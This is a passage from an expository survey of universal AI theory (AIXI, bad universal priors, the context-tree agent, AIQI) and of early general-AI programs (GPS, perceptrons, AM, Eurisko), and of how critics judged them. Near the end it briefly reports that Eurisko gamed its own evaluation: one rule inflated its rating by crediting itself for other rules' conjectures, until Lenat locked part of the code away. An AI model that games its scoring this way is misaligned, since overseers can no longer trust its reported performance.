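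AIXI's predictions also become accurate, because the limit on the total error of Solomonoff's mixture applies to them. But the limit covers only predictions about the actions AIXI takes, so its beliefs about a lever it never pulls can stay wrong forever.

### Starting weights that ruin the agent

If the two programs in the example swapped lengths, the right lever would score higher, 2.5 to 1.875. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice can make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly.

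Their main construction starts from any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They define an environment, "hell", that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. They then build a mixture that gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary universal mixture a weight of *ε*/2, for a small *ε*.

1. While the agent follows the policy, hell and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can shift weight between them, so the agent's probability for hell stays at 1/(1 + *ε*).
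2. If the agent deviates, hell pays 0 and the ordinary mixture pays at most 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected reward is therefore at most *ε*/(1 + *ε*), which is less than *ε*.
3. The agent keeps to the policy for as long as it expects more than *ε* from it.

With *ε* = 0.01, the agent would stay with a policy that earns 2% of the possible reward, because it is 99% sure that any change would lead to ruin.

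A pure predictor recovers from bad starting weights because it sees the same data whatever it predicts. An agent's actions affect which data it sees, so it can avoid the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem, which limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal computer.

Leike and Hutter also construct a universal computer that makes AIXI indifferent between all actions throughout its lifetime of *m* steps. Every program for this computer begins with *m* bits that specify which of the agent's actions to reverse. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so on average the choice of action makes no difference. They call this computer unnatural because even its shortest program has more than *m* bits.

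The intelligence measure has the same weakness. If AIXI takes its starting weights from one universal computer, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another, while a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Defenders of AIXI therefore have to argue for a particular language, although these proofs don't show that an ordinary programming language would have such effects.

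### Why no agent is optimal everywhere

Better starting weights would not remove every problem. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether any agent could eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Their strict standard requires the value of the agent's behaviour to approach the best possible value. The weaker standard requires this only on average over time, so the agent can keep making mistakes as long as they become ever rarer.

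No agent with a fixed rule for choosing actions can meet the strict standard. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. To be optimal here, the agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is the same, except that after that point, a long enough run of "down" makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this and keeps getting 0.5, although a policy with a value of at least 0.75 exists.

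No computable agent of this kind can meet even the weaker standard. The proof adapts Putnam's diagonal argument by using an environment that runs the agent's own program and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program picks. An incomputable agent can meet the weaker standard if it discounts future rewards by a fixed percentage per step. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would meet it, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI doesn't, because it stops exploring too soon. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that meets the standard, which resembles AIXI but has an extra rule that makes it explore.

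Sunehag and Hutter (2012) observe in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that agents like AIXI can fail even with a finite list of possible environments, as in the lever example. They propose an optimistic agent, which acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that still fits the data, and drops that environment if it turns out to be wrong. In the lever example, this agent pulls right immediately. Given any finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one, it eventually acts optimally.

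But if the right lever breaks the machine, no action earns anything after the optimist pulls it, so the optimist still counts as optimal even though it has ruined itself. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this defect in their definitions and think it is unavoidable wherever mistakes can be permanent. A guarantee of eventual optimality is therefore less useful than it sounds for a learner that has to act in the real world.

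AIXI also does not model itself as part of its environment. It considers only computable environments, and because AIXI is itself incomputable, none of them can contain another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment. Two identical agents of this kind can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. They can cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. These agents are also idealised, and rely on a hypothetical oracle that no computer could provide.

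Approximating AIXI's choices directly would not give a usable program. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), if the agent plans for only a fixed number of steps, a computer's successive guesses will eventually settle on a nearly optimal action, but as with Solomonoff's mixture, nobody could tell when they had settled. For an agent with an unlimited future, the paper's method also needs a device that solves the halting problem.

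### The version that ran

Veness and colleagues replaced both of the parts that make AIXI impossible to run. In place of all programs, they used *context tree weighting*, a prediction method from the 1990s. The agent records its history as bits, and each context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. One tree might use only the last bit, while another looks further back if the last bit was 0. For each pattern, the tree counts which bits followed it. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it gives another 1 the probability

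(*b* + 1/2) / (*a* + *b* + 1),

which is 0.7 after one 0 and three 1s.

There are 5 possible trees with a depth of up to 2, and 677 with a depth of up to 4. For a depth of 32, the smallest in the experiments, the number of trees has about 760 million digits. Yet the method calculates the exact weighted average over all of them, with more weight on smaller trees, in a number of steps proportional to the depth. It does this with one rule for each point where a tree can branch:

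P(node) = 1/2 × P(from the counts at this node) + 1/2 × P(left branch) × P(right branch).

The two halves stand for the trees that stop at this node and the trees that continue. Each new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so updating the average is fast.

The scaled-down agent saves computation by leaving out nearly all programs. Suppose the reward were 1 whenever the agent's last 20 actions included an odd number of left turns. A one-line program could predict this perfectly, but a context tree would need separate counts for more than a million action sequences, and the agent would have to experience each of them.

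*Monte Carlo tree search* replaces exact planning. In the Pacman test, an agent with 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations would have to consider more than 10²¹ futures to look four steps ahead. The search instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures. In each simulation, it favours actions that have done well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and draws the results from the context trees. Once it reaches a new situation, it fills the remaining steps with random actions. After the simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

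AIXI's formula has no separate rule for exploration, because the best plan already includes gathering information whenever doing so increases expected total reward. The built agent planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few to include most of the later benefits of information. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random much of the time at first and less often later. They used the same code for every test but chose the exploration rate, tree depth and planning horizon separately for each one.

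### What the agent learned

Most of the tests were standard small problems in which the agent sees only part of the situation:

- The one-dimensional maze has four cells in a row that all look the same, with a reward in one of them.
- In the cheese maze, a mouse senses only the walls next to it.
- The 4×4 grid also gives no useful observations. The agent earns 1 in one corner and then lands in a random cell.
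- In Tiger, one door hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. In the extended version, the gold is worth 30, and the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before it opens a door.
- In tic-tac-toe, the opponent moves at random.
- In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random.
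- Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the opponent follows a fixed strategy from game theory.

The agent came close to optimal play on all of them with these resources:

| Test | Steps of experience | Search time per step | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
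| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The rock-paper-scissors result is more impressive than it looks. To get the top score, the agent has to play paper when the opponent's rock is predictable and scissors in the other rounds, since losing to rock makes the opponent predictable again. This plan earns 0.25 per round, the best possible average, and the agent found it without being told the rules or the opponent's habit.

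To test how much the planning contributed, Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that compares only the first actions and chooses the later ones at random. On Extended Tiger, which requires several actions in the right order, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In rock-paper-scissors it fell from 0.25 to 0.20, and on the other tests it hardly changed. They suspect that their modest set of tests rewarded accurate prediction more than planning.

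The agent needed a lot of experience to learn such simple games. Tic-tac-toe has only 19,683 board patterns, even counting impossible ones, yet the agent made half a million moves to learn to beat an opponent that played at random. Still, it matched or beat two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every test those two could run. Veness and colleagues wrote their own versions of both and tuned U-Tree for each test.

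The hardest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could sense nearby walls, ghosts and food in direct line of sight, and the smell of food, but it had no map. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score rose with experience and search time, but nobody knows the best possible score, which makes its play hard to judge.

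### A cheaper agent without a model of the world

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed the model of the environment and the planning. For each possible action, their agent, AIQI, directly predicts how much reward it will collect over the next several steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and otherwise acts at random.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour, if its settings suit that margin. This is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem because AIQI never stops exploring at random, so it will eventually try even a long run of "down". But if 1% of its actions were random and the reward required ten "downs" in a row, AIQI would produce that run by chance only about once in 10²³ steps. The proof also assumes that AIQI's predictors include a correct account of its own future rewards. Kim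 and Lee again use a hypothetical oracle to satisfy this assumption for a broad class of environments.

Giving up the model has another disadvantage. When AIXI learns from a record of someone else's actions, it can work out a better policy if the record makes that possible. AIQI may just choose the actions that brought the other agent the most reward. For example, if a ten-step task gives a high reward only when every step is right, and the other agent usually made a mistake after starting well, AIQI would learn to avoid the correct first steps.

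The version that Kim and Lee tested uses context trees for its predictions. They compared it with the earlier agent on three of the same problems, with eight runs each. AIQI collected more reward for the same computing time on all three, largely because it needs no search before each action. But the earlier agent had far fewer resources than it needs for near-optimal play:

| Test | Steps needed | Steps allowed | Simulations per step needed | Simulations per step allowed |
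|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 250 | 200 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 40 |

AIQI ran for 100,000 steps. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the earlier agent can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computing. Their experiment therefore shows that AIQI needs less computing on small problems, but it doesn't show that AIQI can learn harder ones.

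### Why the problems stayed small

Sixteen years after the first experiments, the test problems in Kim and Lee's work were still a 4×4 grid and a three-card poker game. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, or several hundredfold over that period. Kim and Lee's choice of tests is weak evidence that this design would not scale, because their main aim was a proof. The way context trees learn is a better reason for doubt.

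A context tree keeps separate counts for each pattern, and what it learns about one pattern doesn't carry over to similar ones. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, and the deepest trees in the experiments looked back only about 100 bits. Deeper trees would run at an acceptable speed, since computing time grows only in proportion to depth. But the number of patterns can double with each extra bit, and no agent could run long enough to encounter them all. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

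The agent was therefore limited by data rather than computing time. One fairly simple program learned eight different tasks on an ordinary workstation, which supports the claim that the agent works on small problems, but not that it works on "almost anything". Its failure to scale counts against context trees as a general inductive bias, though a better predictor in the same design might have scaled.

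### What an approximation inherits

Sterkenburg argues that calling a program an approximation of the universal ideal is almost uninformative. For any computable predictor, someone can design a universal computer that runs only that predictor within a chosen limit on time and program length. By this standard, even a one-line predictor that repeats the last symbol approximates Solomonoff's mixture. Every approximation that can run also loses the ideal's distinctive advantage, universal reliability. The only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, which doesn't help anyone choose between approximations.

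Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, see AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. They note that some algorithms get closer to it as computing power grows, although the simplest ones need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't include instructions for building an engine. They concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that the choice of universal computer may matter in practice.

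The experiments support Sterkenburg on prediction. The built agent's guarantees come from the mathematics of context trees and cover only environments that depend on a limited amount of recent history. Its near-optimal behaviour also depends on the assumption that no mistake is permanent. The agent is biased towards recent bits, and nothing in AIXI's formula favours this bias over another. The bias explains why the agent did well at rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent's habit depends on the previous round, and why it could not handle images.

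Sterkenburg's argument is about predictors, but an agent also has to plan and explore, and there the theory did offer some guidance. Veness and colleagues took the split between predictor and planner from AIXI's formula, and the planner proved essential for some tasks, such as Extended Tiger. The danger described in the theorems about agents that stop exploring is real, and Kim and Lee's proof depends on exploration that never ends. But AIQI, which has no planner, did better on a small budget, so the formula is not a reliable guide to which parts a practical agent needs.

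AIXI's score is harder to use as an upper limit than the comparison with thermodynamics suggests. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work, and anyone can measure how close a real engine comes. AIXI's score is incomputable and depends on the choice of universal computer. It is also an average over all environments, so it sets no limit on what an agent can earn in any one of them. For Kuhn poker, Veness and colleagues instead used a limit from game theory, an average of 1/18 of a chip per round.

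## How did critics judge the early proposals, and were they right?

Veness and colleagues published scores for eight problems, so readers could judge what their agent had learned. Earlier claims of generality came with much less evidence, so critics had to rely on proofs, close reading or intuition. Enough time has now passed to check who was right about three of the early systems.

### The General Problem Solver

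Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. They had students think aloud while doing logic exercises and built the method they observed into a program. They claimed this one method would work in any field where a problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted steps. GPS did not learn from one problem to the next, but it was an early attempt to separate a general method from knowledge about particular tasks.

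The method is *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks the most important difference and looks up a step that tends to reduce it. If that step doesn't fit the current situation, the program works on the smaller problem of changing the situation so that it does.

The online reference *General Problem Solver* reproduces a run in which GPS turns the logical expression "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

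1. R is on the left but belongs on the right. GPS swaps the two sides, which gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. The left part contains "if... then" where the goal has "or". One rule for producing an "or" works only on expressions that contain an "and". Making the left part fit that rule looks no easier than the original problem, so GPS gives up on it.
3. Another rule turns "if A, then B" into "not A, or B". The two "nots" cancel, which gives "(P or Q) and R".
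4. P and Q are in the wrong order. GPS swaps them and reaches the goal.

People had done much of the work in advance. They wrote the logic rules, chose which differences the program could detect, ranked those differences by difficulty, and filled in a table showing which rules reduce which differences. Someone had to prepare the same kind of material for every new field. Critics objected that choosing such a representation is often the hardest part of solving a problem.

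Saul Amarel illustrated the point in 1968 with a puzzle that GPS could solve. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program that tracks the boat and each person separately has 2⁷ = 128 situations to consider. But it doesn't matter which missionaries or cannibals are on a bank, so a program that only counts them has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. Amarel himself found a series of reformulations that left very little search.

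George Ernst and Newell reported in 1969 on GPS's attempts at eleven kinds of task, including simple calculus, parsing sentences and the Tower of Hanoi. They largely accepted the criticism, and their book examines how a program's internal representation limits the problems it can attempt. One task was to find a walk that crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. Leonhard Euler had proved, by counting the bridges at each piece of land, that no such walk exists. GPS could only try one route after another, because its version of the problem could not express an argument about counting.

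The critics were right about GPS. OOPS later depended on its designer in the same way, since Schmidhuber supplied an instruction for moving a disk. But no one could tell from GPS whether another program might find a good representation for itself.

### How the perceptron learns

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the *perceptron* to learn from examples instead of following rules people had written. In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The machine Rosenblatt built had 400 light sensors and learned to tell simple shapes apart.

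A perceptron unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. One extra input is always 1, so its weight acts as an adjustable threshold. The learning rule changes the weights only when the unit is wrong. It adds the inputs to the weights if the unit outputs 0 when the correct answer is 1, and subtracts them if the unit outputs 1 when the correct answer is 0.

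Suppose the unit has to learn "or", which is 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1. All the weights start at 0, and the unit goes through the cases 00, 01, 10 and 11 repeatedly. It makes four mistakes:

| Mistake on | Correct answer | New weight of the constant | New weight of input 1 | New weight of input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
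| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the last set of weights, all four answers are correct.

The *perceptron convergence theorem* guarantees this kind of success. Write the correct answers as *y* = 1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. Suppose some list of weights *u*, scaled to length 1, puts every example *x* on the correct side with a margin of at least *γ*, meaning that *y*(*u*·*x*) ≥ *γ*. Suppose also that no example is longer than *R*. Then the unit makes at most *R*²/*γ*² mistakes, however many examples it sees. The proof follows the current weights *w*, which start at zero:

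1. Each mistake adds *yx* to *w*, so *u*·*w* grows by at least *γ*. After *k* mistakes, *u*·*w* ≥ *kγ*.
2. The squared length of *w* changes by 2*y*(*w*·*x*) + |*x*|². The first term is never positive after a mistake, because *w* had *x* on the wrong side or exactly on the boundary. After *k* mistakes, |*w*|² is therefore at most *kR*².
3. Since *u* has length 1, *u*·*w* cannot exceed |*w*|. So *kγ* ≤ *R*√*k*, which gives *k* ≤ *R*²/*γ*².

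For "or", *R*² is 3, and the weights (−1, 2, 2)/3 give a margin of 1/3. The theorem therefore allows up to 27 mistakes, compared with the four in the table.

This is a much stronger guarantee than most general learners have, because it limits the number of mistakes and each step takes very little computing. But it applies only if suitable weights exist. For *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, they do not. Let *b* be the weight of the constant input and *w*₁ and *w*₂ the other two weights. The unit would need

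- *b* ≤ 0 for the case 00,
- *b* + *w*₁ > 0 for 10,
- *b* + *w*₂ > 0 for 01,
- *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 0 for 11.

Adding the two middle conditions gives 2*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 0. Adding the other two gives 2*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result. No training method can find weights that meet all four conditions, because none exist.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's machine was more powerful than a single unit because it had a layer of fixed detectors between the sensors and the adjustable weights. One detector that fires only when both inputs are 1 is enough to compute exclusive-or, because (input 1) + (input 2) − 2 × (detector) is above zero when exactly one input is 1 and zero otherwise. Rosenblatt had also proved that a perceptron with enough detectors can represent any classification of its inputs.

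In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert therefore asked how much of a picture each detector has to see. One of their test tasks was parity, which here means deciding whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. They proved that for a picture with *n* points, at least one detector has to look at all *n* of them:

1. Suppose each detector looks at no more than *k* points, and the weighted sum is above zero exactly when the number of black points is odd.
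2. Rearranging the points does not change how many are black. If we average the sum over all rearrangements, it therefore stays on the correct side of zero.
3. The average depends only on the number of black points, *m*, and it is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. For example, a detector that fires when two particular points are both black does so in a fraction *m*(*m* − 1)/*n*(*n* − 1) of the rearrangements, which has degree 2.
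4. As *m* goes from 0 to *n*, the polynomial has to cross zero *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross zero at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

With Rosenblatt's 400 sensors, computing parity would require at least one detector that takes input from all 400 points. That detector could compute parity by itself, leaving the adjustable weights little to learn.

Their other well-known result concerns connectedness, or whether all the black parts of a picture form one piece, when each detector sees only a small area. A simple version of the proof uses three long horizontal lines, one above the other. At each end, a short bar joins either the top two lines or the bottom two. If the two bars join different pairs, all three lines form one piece, but if they join the same pair, one line stays separate.

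When the lines are long enough, no detector covers both ends, so the weighted sum is a contribution from the left end, plus one from the right end, plus a fixed amount from everything else. That gives the same four conditions as exclusive-or, and they contradict each other in the same way.

Short programs can do both tasks. For example, a program can compute parity by storing a single bit and flipping it at every black point. So the theorems show that adding up local evidence is an inductive bias that doesn't suit some very simple tasks.

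### Their guess about more layers

The theorems cover perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert also commented on machines with several such layers. They gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called for research to confirm or reject it.

The mathematician H. D. Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. For example, nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and tell whether it has an odd number of dots. Because Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception, failing at such tasks did not count heavily against his project. This was a fair answer to anyone who took the theorems as proof that perceptrons were useless, but it left open how to train more layers.

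Researchers already knew that a second layer could compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are 1, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. The difficulty was learning the hidden units' weights. Since a perceptron unit jumps from 0 to 1, a tiny change in a hidden weight usually has no effect on the output, and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

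*Backpropagation* solves this by using units whose output rises smoothly. The learner can then use calculus to work out how each weight affects the final error, starting at the output layer and moving backwards, and change every weight slightly to reduce that error. Several people had found versions of the method earlier, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Their network learned exclusive-or after 558 passes through the four cases. Another network learned parity for four inputs after 2,825 passes through all sixteen cases.

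Minsky and Papert answered in a new edition in 1988 that such small demonstrations did not show how training time would grow on larger problems. This doubt was reasonable, and partly right on parity, because the statistical-query limit applies to learners that rely on averages, however many layers they have. But "sterile" was wrong as a general judgement, since multilayer networks became the basis of modern AI. Minsky and Papert had also taken the lack of an equivalent to the perceptron convergence theorem as a bad sign. Backpropagation still has no such theorem for networks in general, but it works well without one.

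### AM, the automated mathematician

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, searched for interesting mathematical ideas. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM applied 250 rules of thumb to about a hundred simple concepts from set theory and, in an hour, rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also produced the statement that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, though it could not prove it.

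AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it. Its rules gave each task reasons and a priority, and AM worked on the task with the highest priority. A typical run completed about 200 tasks and added about 185 concepts. Lenat considered 25 of these concepts very good, 100 acceptable and 60 a waste of effort.

AM's most impressive step was from sets to numbers. Haase, who partly rebuilt AM, explains this step in *Discovery Systems* (1987). AM started with a definition of equal lists and generalised it to lists of the same size. A rule called CANONIZE then searched for an operation that would turn any two lists of the same size into equal lists. The resulting operation replaces every element with the symbol T, so (dog, cat, fish) and (red, green, blue) both become (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers".

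AM then restricted its list operations to the new objects, which gave it addition and multiplication. It found that some, but not most, factorisations consist of two numbers, and it reached the primes by looking at which numbers factor this way. When it restricted addition to primes, the results seemed to include every even number, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

### What readers found inside AM

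Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM to argue that AI researchers often built large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory the programs contained, which left others with nothing to build on. AM's techniques seemed obscure to them despite its performance. They compared Lenat's general account of a simple, uniform system with his detailed lists of rules, and in several places they had to guess what the program did.

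Lenat confirmed their guesses. For example, he had described rules as belonging to particular concepts, but AM kept all the rules for suggesting new tasks in one separate list. It ran them only when the best remaining task had a low priority. His thesis presents 243 rules, but the code contained about 150, some very large, because he had programmed several rules together and then described them separately. He maintained that the control procedure worked as he had described it and that the complications were inside the rules.

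That defence is a large concession, because a one-sentence summary of a rule that contains a large block of special code can make the program look much simpler than it is. CANONIZE, the rule behind the most celebrated step in AM's run, is an example. Lenat described it as covering any pair of properties where one generalises the other, but according to Haase, the code recognised only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as reordering or adding elements. The lists of Ts had no further structure for the rule to work on, so it succeeded once and could never succeed again.

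### The fit between Lisp and mathematics

Lenat developed his own explanation with John Seely Brown and published it in 1984 in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. In the abstract, they recall that they had first blamed AM's limits on its inability to discover new rules of thumb. Producing such rules proved much harder than they expected, and the attempt led them to a different account of why AM had succeeded at all.

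Lenat sets out this account in detail in *EURISKO*. AM stored each concept's definition as a short program in the language Lisp. The definition of "set of sets", for instance, checks that an object is a set and that each of its elements is a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" and get "list of lists", which also makes sense. Lisp's designers based it on mathematics, so small changes to short Lisp programs often give meaningful mathematical ideas. AM was really searching through small Lisp programs, and Lenat writes that this makes its success look "much more like a fluke".

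This also explains why AM ran out of discoveries. As it built new concepts from old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes to half a page of code rarely produce anything useful. Universal search has the same problem with long programs. Lenat had unintentionally made the first solutions short by choosing Lisp.

### Eurisko

The rules of thumb had no such fit with Lisp. When Lenat applied AM's methods to them, the results were nearly always useless, because each rule was a large block of code. His next program, Eurisko, divided the rules into many small labelled parts. The average part shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce good rules again. The claim for Eurisko was therefore more ambitious than the one for AM, since Eurisko was supposed to discover both new concepts and new rules for discovering them, in any suitable field.

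Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship has about 50 features with about 10 possible values, which allows roughly 10⁵⁰ designs. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long, and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. According to the writer George Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles.

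The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Typical opponents had about 20 big ships. In the first exchange of fire, Eurisko's side would lose about 15 ships and the opponent 5, which left 81 against 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko's side had 46 ships and the opponent had 1. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

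Lenat checked Eurisko's work about every twelve hours of computing time, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He divides the credit for winning about 60 to 40 between himself and Eurisko, and says neither could have won without the other. He describes many of the discoveries as loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on the crew reduced the number of people on board to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

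The program also exploited its own scoring system. One new rule quickly reached a value of 999 out of 1,000, and Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a highly rated conjecture. He had to put part of the code where the program could not change it.

Eurisko worked in eight fields, so it was more general than AM, but its results were uneven. It did best at fleet design and three-dimensional computer chips, where few people had looked before. In mathematics, it ran for 500 hours and produced 200 concepts that Lenat, who wrote the program, considered interesting, but no powerful new rules specific to set theory or number theory. Its most general methods, such as trying candidates and testing them, rarely led to anything useful and ended up with low ratings. Lenat concluded that writing a specific rule for a new situation was usually more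 efficient. His findings are discouraging for the claim that a simple general learner can work.

### Competing explanations and the recovered code

*Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987) lists three explanations Lenat had given for AM's success and failure: the rules of thumb, the fit with Lisp, and a lack of the vast common knowledge that people share. Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of them and suggested a fourth, that AM's basic operations for combining concepts generate so many interesting ideas that even a crude search would find them. He cited a program by Wei-Min Shen that tried its operations exhaustively and rediscovered arithmetic up to logarithms, without changing the code inside any concept.

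Some of Lenat's early experiments showed that AM's task priorities saved a great deal of time. When AM chose at random from the top 20 tasks, major discoveries took about three times as long. In a harsher test, AM started with equal ratings for all concepts, kept every task that its rules of thumb had ever proposed, and chose among them at random. That slowed it by a factor of at least a hundred. But the rules still proposed the tasks in both tests, so only an ablation that removed the rules could show whether AM needed them. Shen's result suggests that for arithmetic, a well-chosen set of operations may be enough.

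Ritchie (1991) observed in *Learning from am* that very little research had built on AM, and linked this to how hard its performance was to replicate or extend. Access to the code also became a problem. Lenat told readers of his thesis where to find AM's files, but he kept Eurisko's code private and later said he had no copy of either program.

In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer searched for the file names given in the thesis and found AM and Eurisko in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files. A password had protected the files while Lenat was alive. White_Flame describes the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another programmer then ran Eurisko, almost unchanged, in a modern version of the same Lisp system, and seveno4 gives instructions for doing this in *EURISKO*. One of AM's recovered files is much newer than the others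 and may not match the program in the thesis. Researchers could check the files against *AM coding in Interlisp*, a printout of AM from December 1975 in Stanford's library.

The recovered code shows that Eurisko existed as a working program, which some had doubted, but it has not yet settled why either program succeeded. White_Flame has not reported repeating the Traveller victory, and running the code alone would not repeat it, because Lenat's nightly deletions and rewards were part of the process. Researchers could now run an experiment that Lenat never reported, starting Eurisko with the same 146 concepts and seeing what fleet it designs without human intervention.

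### Three general criticisms

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against naming parts of a program after the abilities they are supposed to have. If a programmer calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, both the programmer and readers may assume that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and then checking whether anyone still believes that it understands. He thought that GPS, one of his examples, would have caused less excitement if it had been called "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

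McDermott's test gives a mixed result for AM. Without the name "Numbers", CANONIZE produced only lists of identical symbols, and Haase notes that Lenat supplied the connection to counting. But AM went on to use those lists to define addition, multiplication and primes, and these definitions work under any name. The test removes credit that a program gets only from its labels, but it cannot show that the program is weak. A perceptron, for example, learns "or" whatever anyone calls it. McDermott's advice is easy to follow and applies to any proposal whose diagram has a box marked "reasoning" or "world model".

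Minsky made a more sweeping claim in *The Society of Mind* (1986): "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought intelligence comes from a great variety of specialised processes working together, not from any single principle. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process lies behind everything complicated a mind does. He described the human mind as a system of many interdependent parts that evolved together, on several levels from the senses up to deliberation. AIXI, whose definition fits on one line, is a clear example of the kind of theory he distrusted.

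Eurisko gives Minsky and Yudkowsky some support, since its specific rules were far more useful than its general ones. But their arguments are mainly about the finished mind, and a short learning algorithm could still produce a mind with thousands of specialised parts. To rule that out, they would have needed to show that the parts cannot arise through learning, and neither did. The comparison with physics can also support the case for a short algorithm, because short physical laws govern extremely complicated objects.

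Minsky's and Yudkowsky's views are still useful as warnings against assuming that a simple principle must exist. But neither is precise enough for a single experiment to refute it. A defender can always describe a successful system as many tricks by counting what it has learned, or as one trick by counting only its training rule.

### Where the critics went wrong

The criticisms that lasted were about specific systems. It has been proved that no weights let a single unit compute exclusive-or. The objections to GPS and AM came from examining what people had put into each program, and the programs' creators largely accepted them. However, a small change to a system can mean that such a criticism no longer applies. Adding one detector is enough for exclusive-or, and Haase designed a replacement for CANONIZE whose results the rule could use again.

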